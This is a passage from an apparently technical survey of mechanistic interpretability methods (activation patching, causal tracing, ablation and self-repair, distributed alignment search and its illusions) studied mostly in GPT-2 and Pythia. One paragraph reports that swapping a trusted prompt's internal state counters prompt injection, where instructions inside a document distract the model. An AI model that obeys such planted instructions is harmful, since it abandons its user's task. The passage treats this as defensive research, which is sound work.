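| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, but reversing the name alone does not. The logit difference is roughly 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is +1 or −1 for the original or reversed position, and n is +1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or other name. Reversing both signals changes the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. If the two names had actually exchanged roles in the sentence, it would average about −3.55, so these four heads account for roughly 95% of the difference between the two sentences.

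The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving these heads a reversed position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as giving one to the inhibition heads did. Giving them a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' result for the inhibition heads' narrow channels.

Later work reproduces most of the circuit but not every link. *MURANO* (2026) tested the mover heads one at a time. Patching the inhibition heads' signal to the query of head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the clean and altered prompts, and the same patch for head 10.0 lowered it by 22.8%. For head 9.6, the patch raised it by 4.9%. Wang and colleagues had measured only the combined effect through all three queries, which can hide an exception like this.

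*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recovered the main heads by ordinary patching in about seven minutes on a CPU, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the backward search from the output. Researchers still have to interpret the patching scores. For example, *From Correlation to Cause* calls head 10.7 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as a negative mover.

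### The altered prompt and the metric

The heads a researcher finds depend on which words the altered prompt changes. Zhang and Nanda first changed only the second "John" and restored the heads one at a time, counting a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They found at most one of the three mover heads this way, whether they measured the effect by probability or by logit difference. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, almost every version of the method found all three.

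Patching traces only what differs between the prompts. If only the second "John" changes to "Mary", the two names still first appear in the same places, and the prompts differ only in which name is the answer. Changing the names themselves reveals the attention heads that move them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when looking for components, and a wide range of changes when testing a finished explanation.

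Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens instead of replacing the tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that this disrupted the mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 58% of their attention. Replacing a token kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles, while noise split the attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the inhibition heads' values gave a score of only 0.49 with noise, compared with 1.04 with token replacement. Noise also made head 0.10, which normally helps with the task, appear to hurt performance.

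Probability is a poor metric for finding components that make the right answer less likely. In the altered run with a replaced token, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Negative mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names at random, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative mover showed up, though the logit difference revealed both.

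The logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda recommend using it, along with real replacement tokens wherever possible. They tested only restoring states, so their results don't show whether inserting altered states is equally sensitive to these choices.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The best-known use of noise is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues (2022) developed to find where models store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example of the Space Needle, which a model places in Seattle with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores states from the clean run, usually from several neighbouring layers at once, and measures how much of the probability returns:

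tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

On average, MLP effects were largest in early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore designed an editing method, ROME, that changes one MLP weight matrix in one of these layers so that the model gives a new answer.

Zhang and Nanda's results make this location less certain. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a real replacement subject. Restoring several layers at once also gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately.

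Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

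Part of the reason is that ROME nearly always works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because tracing also added little across four editing methods and five kinds of edit. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a noised subject, the same situation as in tracing.

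The result refutes the assumption that causal tracing can identify the best layer to edit. It also means a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored at that layer, just as changing the verb through h3 doesn't show that h3 carries grammatical number. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others.

The result doesn't refute activation patching as a test of what a network uses. Hase and colleagues still think tracing helps show where states carry a fact, and ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

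A better way of locating facts might still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. Causal tracing selected a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, which the paper says makes edits less robust. The paper proposes editing the lookup components instead, but its comparison of weights can't test this proposal because the method selects lookup components by definition.

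### The same division in 18 models

One circuit in GPT-2 small provides little evidence about other models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) applied activation patching to 18 models, from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their 15 sets of prompts all required the model to find a piece of information in a context. For example, a prompt might tell a story and then ask which city it takes place in.

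They took two prompts with different stories and different questions, and copied the whole state at the last token from one into the other. Only the last position changed, so later layers could still read the second story from the earlier positions. The result in Pythia-2.8B depended on the layer:

| Layer of the swap | Pythia-2.8B's answer |
|---|---|
| Before 13 | second question, second story |
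| 15–16 | first question, second story |
| After 27 | first question, first story |

When researchers copied the last token's middle-layer state from one prompt into another, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answered ordinary prompts. In the middle layers, this state therefore contains the question but not yet the answer, and later layers use it to search the story. The same pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task tested. The main exception was an abstract pattern-copying task in large models. The swap also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state represents more than the question's wording or layout.

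A swapped state could have produced the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. To check this in Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor wrote prompts that combined the first question with the second story. The late components' attention patterns and direct effects on the answer differed by less than 12% between these prompts and the runs with swapped states.

The swap can also counter prompt injection, in which text inside a document distracts a model from its task. Copying the state from a trusted prompt that asked for the city into prompts whose stories contained a distracting instruction raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410M and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12B. The two models were given different distractions. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, but these tests always used the same question, and the method doesn't ensure that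 the model reads the story correctly.

The division between layers is much more consistent across inputs than the set of heads involved. Some heads in Pythia-2.8B retrieve a particular city, such as Cusco, but contribute little for other cities. A search for the heads that read the city would therefore, if it used only stories about Cusco, find heads that hardly matter when the story is set in Paris.

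## Deleting components, and why the rest of the network compensates

In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much worse the result is. Unlike activation patching, ablation doesn't need a second prompt that differs from the first in the right way, so it can be used for behaviours where nobody knows how to write one.

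### What to put in the component's place

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | its average output over a set of texts | What happens if only the constant part of its output remains? |
| Resample | its output on a random other text | What happens if its output belongs to the wrong text? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without the component's information about this text? |

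Setting a component's output to zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on its average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of texts. The choice of texts also matters. Every indirect-object sentence repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated. They therefore averaged over the prompts with three different names from their path patching.

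Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the text as a different one or ends up in a state that it never met in training. To measure importance, they want the first kind with as little as possible of the second, so they choose the constant

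a* = argmin_a E_x L(M(x; a), M(x))

where M(x) is the full model's output on text x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less damage. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

In the three-number example, suppose three quarters of the sentences have plural subjects, so the average of h1 is 0.5. Zero ablation of h1 gives y = 0 on every sentence, and mean ablation gives y = 1. On a plural sentence, y is normally 2, so h1 seems twice as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. On a singular sentence, mean ablation has the larger effect, because it moves y from −2 to 1 and changes the verb. The last column below gives the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new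 probabilities are from the original ones. It is averaged over all sentences and assumes that the model chooses only between the two verb forms.

| Ablation of h1 | New h1 | New y | Damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 | +2 or −2 | 0.57 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Resample and optimal ablation remove the same information, so spoofing accounts for the whole difference between 0.57 and 0.25. A quarter of the time, resampling gives a plural sentence the signal for a singular one. All four methods correctly show that h2 and h3 make no difference.

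Spoofing also has a large effect in real models. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that for the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to patching from prompts with different names (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation).

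The optimal constant depends on what the output is compared with. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. But it minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss, which compares the output with the right answer instead of the full model's answer. In the three-number example, setting h3 to about 0.16 would lower that loss, because it pushes every sentence towards the more common plural through the dormant pathway. h3 would then seem to be harming the model, even though it never affects the output on natural text.

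### When other components take over

A small ablation effect doesn't show that nothing reads the component, even with the best replacement value. When Wang and colleagues deleted all three mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model does read these heads' output. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now supplying the name. They labelled the eight with the largest direct effect as backup heads. Four of these closely resemble mover heads in the intact model, and the other four attend to names in different ways.

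Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct effect and ablation effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The ablation effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt.

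The ablation effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

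Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

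Some of the repair comes from normalisation alone. If an ablation shrinks the final state from size S to size S′, everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. Deleting the head would be expected to lower the logit by 0.5, but if S/S′ rises by 2%, the change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

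Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the two together add 0.3x. Deleting the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produced much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

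Attention heads can cancel each other in the same way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Copy Suppression*, 2023) found that head 10.7, a negative mover, lowers the logit of any word that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", it makes a second "love" less likely. Deleting the mover heads leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task, and most of the rest came from backup heads, which compensate through a different mechanism.

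The backup heads may be quiet because the mover heads have already copied the name. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the earlier state that the mover heads read, the backup heads began copying names too. They also argue that researchers can still find circuits despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the others and still stand out after partial repair. However, a search may misclassify borderline components.

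### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the deleted one in the intact model. Deletion can't reveal this because it compares only the intact model with the model missing that component, so they varied the signal gradually.

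Researchers gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each was true or false. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons. Setting these neurons to the values they took on the other statement in the pair removed 53–57% of the margin.

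Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, they set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

The dose λ is +1 at the clean value, 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. To measure a later component at a given dose, they used a nested intervention:

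1. Run the first statement with the core at dose λ, and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at the same dose, and save the later component's activation.
3. Run the first statement again at dose λ, insert the saved activation, and record the margin.

The component's contribution E(λ) is the first margin minus the second. It is positive if the component supports the right answer at that dose. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

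E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal about the answer, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how the contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a positive slope, which reinforce the core, relays, and those with a negative slope, which oppose it, counterweights.

Suppose own = 0.3 and γ = −0.5. In the intact model, the component contributes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, slightly favouring the wrong answer. Deleting the core's signal sets λ to 0, which changes the contribution to +0.3. A researcher who saw only these two numbers would conclude that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B behaved like this on true statements, going from −1.42 in the intact model to +0.47 with the core fully reversed.

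Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them opposing and 16 reinforcing. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where they explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the core's signal is gone. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because the test doses lie between the fitted ones and a quadratic curve predicted the responses better. The response also levels off beyond −1.

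The weights partly predict the size of the slope. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's write vector with each component's read weights, much as the composition score does. Better-aligned components had slopes of larger magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative. It also correlated about as well with the components' contributions in the intact model, so it isn't a specific measure of the slope.

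Every replacement value v corresponds to a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. When three quarters of the sentences are plural, mean ablation of h1 is a dose of +0.5 on a plural sentence, which leaves half the signal, and −0.5 on a singular one, which reverses half of it. In the four models, the dose from mean ablation was sometimes about 5 in magnitude, because some pairs differed very little in the core's activation. Variation like this could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test that on ordinary text.

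Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. They also chose components whose write vectors raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they used mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and tested the ten known heads in later layers. Seven fitted the law, all with negative slopes, and head 10.7 had by far the steepest at −0.89. Of the other three, two had slopes too close to zero to detect, and negative mover 11.10 had a curved response that became nearly straight when the core included head 10.7. They accept that their account would be contradicted by a component that had no slope in the intact model and became active only after a deletion.

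### Searching for backups after the deletion

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two numbers, A = 2 and B = 1. Deleting B or changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, so B looks irrelevant. But once A is deleted, deleting B lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup component like B can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant one, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them.

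Their method deletes a chosen set of heads S, then measures how much more each remaining head u matters:

score(u) = effect of deleting u after S − effect of deleting u alone

They measure an effect by the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the researcher has to choose S.

When S was the three mover heads, the method ranked the eight documented backup heads above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. Single ablation scored 0.60, and the best measure taken from the intact model scored 0.67. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their direct effect after the same deletion.

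Gong and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. They deleted other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. They also deleted the mover heads and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, though that last figure varied a lot. The method had found heads that compensate for the deletion, including some missing from the original list.

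It is less informative elsewhere. Across four types of head, its scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Released suppression and active backups

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much repair comes from each source. They deleted heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task and split the result exactly:

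H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference and D is the direct contribution of the deleted heads. R is the reduction in suppression by heads like 10.7, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. When ten heads were deleted from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. The reduction in suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, leaving 0.14 for normalisation.

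They then compared six Pythia models after deletions of similar size, and froze the responding heads at their original outputs to see how much the repair depended on those heads. The table shows three of the models, with all values in logits.

| Model | Contribution deleted | Fall in logit difference | With backups frozen | With backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
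| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The deletion seems harmless in the smallest model, where the logit difference even rises slightly, but freezing both groups of heads reveals nearly the full loss. Most of the repair in that model comes from released suppression. Suppression removes about 25% of the logit difference in the intact 410M model but only 5% in the 12B model, so larger models have less suppression to release and lose more from the deletion. Their backup heads still help, since freezing them in the 12B model removes another 0.30 logits. These results come from one task, but they show that the same ablation result can mean different things in models of different sizes.

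These accounts agree that self-repair happens partly because opposition that was already present weakens. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair in GPT-2 small to the negative heads, and the share for GPT-2 XL, calculated from Gupta and colleagues' figures, is 33%. The accounts also agree that backups respond gradually. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads contributed more as successive mover heads were deleted, which is consistent with a sloping line but not with a simple on-off switch.

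Some of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. A head with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 after the deletion. Gong and colleagues would call this head dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues would say it was already opposing the core before the deletion. The real backup heads weren't fully dormant, since together they added 0.57 to the logit difference before the deletion and 1.68 after it.

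The figures for normalisation also differ, with Ahmad and colleagues attributing at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to it, compared with roughly 30% for Rushing and Nanda. But Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its value for another statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the state, whereas Rushing and Nanda deleted heads, which usually does.

The claim that a single explanation covers both the suppression heads and the backup heads is harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The suppression heads responded to this narrower change, but the backup heads barely did, although they had responded to the full deletion. So the suppression heads seem to read the missing signal directly, while the backup heads depend on changes elsewhere in the network. Both can have a negative slope because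 the dose law describes only how much a component's contribution changes, not how the effect of the deletion reaches that component.

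## Finding the subspace that carries a variable, and detecting false positives

A component's output can carry several properties, so swapping or deleting all of it doesn't show which property a later component used. To separate them, researchers swap only part of a state, usually one direction or a small subspace. They find that part by searching for a swap that has the expected effect on the model's output, but this search can succeed for the wrong reason.

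### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

The theory behind these searches is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network's internal computation. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and proposes which part of the network's state holds each one. For subject-verb agreement, the algorithm might be:

1. Set n to the grammatical number of the subject.
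2. Choose "are" if n is plural and "is" if n is singular.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base sentence, such as "The cup on the table", but replaces the part of the state thought to hold n with the same part from a source sentence, such as "The cups on the table". Under the algorithm, the answer should now be "are". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect on the algorithm and the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats activation patching, concept erasure and several other methods as special cases of the same theory.

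Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It computes

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2,  h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The hypothesis is that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second. Take the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing the first input's value should make the answer "true". But copying h1 from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

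The algorithm is right, but the map is wrong because the hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives two coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly. Swapping the first of these gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true", and every other swap works too.

### Learning the rotation

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and Wu's team introduced in the same paper, learns it by gradient descent:

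1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates, k, that should hold the variable.
2. Multiply the base state and the source state by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, rotate the result back, and let the network continue from there.
4. Work out from the algorithm which answer the network should now give, and adjust R to make that answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
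5. Repeat over many pairs of inputs, then measure the accuracy on new pairs.

If D is a diagonal matrix with ones in its first k places and zeros elsewhere, the new state is

h′ = Rᵀ [D R h_source + (I − D) R h_base]

When k = 1, only the first row of R matters. Calling it v, this becomes

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

A later version called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

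Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and decides whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". DAS found separate subspaces for the two comparisons, with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split that subspace into one part for each word. The subspace held the two words and not the relation between them, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that point. They could not split the equality network's subspaces this way.

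### A swap that works for the wrong reason

In the three-number example, a search with k = 1 should find the direction (1, 0, 0), because swapping h1 alone changes the verb.

Now try v = (0, 1, 1)/√2. The dot product of v with the singular state (−1, −1, 0) is −1/√2, and with the plural state (+1, +1, 0) it is +1/√2. The difference is √2, so the swap adds √2·v = (0, 1, 1) to the singular state:

(−1, −1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 0, 1),  y = 2·(−1) + 4·1 = +2

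The reverse swap takes the plural state to (+1, 0, −1) and y to −2. The accuracy is 100%, even though the reader does not use h2 and h3 never varies on natural inputs. Swapping along h2 alone or h3 alone leaves y unchanged. The combined direction works because h2 differs between the two sentences and h3 can change the output.

For any unit vector v, the swap changes y by

(v·d)(w·v)

where d = (2, 2, 0) is the difference between the plural and singular states and w = (2, 0, 4) holds the reader's weights. The first factor requires v to vary with grammatical number, and the second requires the reader to respond to v. Nothing in the formula requires the same part of v to do both.

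DAS training rewards a higher probability for the predicted answer, so here it favours the v with the largest effect over the correct direction. That v lies halfway between the directions of d and w, at about (0.71, 0.44, 0.55). Swapping along it moves y from −2 to +6.3. About 61% of that change comes through h3, although the change in h1 alone would flip the verb.

### The illusion in GPT-2

The three-number example is a toy network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), relabelled and with the output weights doubled. They call the false result an interpretability illusion and found one in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task.

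They used DAS to look for the signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, which the inhibition heads write and the mover heads read. They trained one direction on the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and another on the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. Both locations lie between the two groups of heads, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer-8 MLP.

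The layer's output matrix W₂ turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that has no effect and swapped activations along the rest. For the residual stream, they removed the part that doesn't affect the mover heads' queries. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

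| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that W₂ maps to zero, and swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly improves the model's performance. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect and has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the mover heads' attention responds most strongly, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

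Makelov and colleagues expect such false directions in most MLPs between two communicating components. An MLP's neurons will usually vary with the signal along some ignored direction, and W₂ can usually write along the direction that the later component reads. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found an even stronger false direction.

Fact editing shows a similar pattern. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits act much like a change along one direction of an MLP's neurons, and this change stops working if the part that W₂ maps to zero is removed. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could insert a fact at layers where causal tracing had not located the fact.

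### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that nothing stops a network's states from having components in directions that later weights ignore, so a correct direction can have a large ignored part. They removed the ignored part from the correct direction (h1 in the notation of the three-number example) and found that only 20% of its effect remained. The same calculation leaves 40% for the false direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, so the false direction looks better than the correct one by this measure.

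This counterexample is weaker than it seems, because Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before swapping along it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but in this network both directions keep 100% of their effect after rescaling. The reader has only one read direction, so whatever remains after the removal lies along it, and swapping along it replaces everything the reader receives. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network. W₂ in GPT-2's MLP responds to 768 directions, so the result there isn't fixed in advance.

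The reply also points out that the toy network has more than one correct description. The reader's output can be rewritten as

y = 2·h1 + 2·(h2 + h3) − 2·(h2 − h3)

On natural inputs, the last two terms carry the same signal and cancel. The false swap changes h2 + h3 but not h2 − h3, so the two terms no longer cancel. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, but think real MLPs are unlikely to contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The experiment with random weights supports their view, since training can't have put a pair of cancelling signals into random matrices.

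The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider an accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, especially as DAS reaches about 70% in the residual stream. They note that a fall in the logit difference can exaggerate a small effect. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, pointing out that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

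The reply's own results support using other measures alongside accuracy. When Wu and colleagues applied DAS to single heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including inhibition head 8.6, which path patching had shown to carry the signal. A low accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a partial contribution, but it does mean that nobody following the usual practice would have reported the MLP direction as a discovery.

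Their criticism of a further experiment on factual recall is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and evaluated it on the same pair. This setup can confirm only the algorithm "return the source's answer", which many directions will implement. The exchange did not settle whether DAS would select a hidden pathway in a real model if it were trained and tested properly.

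### States that no input produces

The false swap produces the state (−1, 0, 1) and the correct swap produces (+1, −1, 0), neither of which occurs naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is normal. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

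They also measured the divergence in practice for three methods: adding the difference between two average states, replacing a state with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as with the mismatched h2 after a swap along h1. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In their example, a score is computed from three ReLU neurons, and a positive score means class A. The third neuron is inactive on every natural input. Adding the difference between the class averages changes the classification of both natural class-B states to A, but in one of the two cases the whole score comes from the third neuron. An edit can also look harmless in one context and change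 the answer in another. Whether the use of a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim, because someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway produces it.

As a partial remedy, they add a term to the DAS training loss that pulls the edited state h′ towards h*, the average of natural states with the intended values of the variables:

½ ‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In synthetic tasks, it also helped the learned directions work on classes outside the training set. But the term penalises all divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee the hidden pathways are inactive.

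The three-number example shows why distance can mislead. The correct swap ends up 2 away from the nearest natural state, and the false swap only 1.41 away.

### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting the pathways themselves in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

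a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and the threshold b is slightly higher than u·x ever gets on the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt, and the model's answers don't change, but an edited state can set it off. Many of the units push towards one of the two answers.

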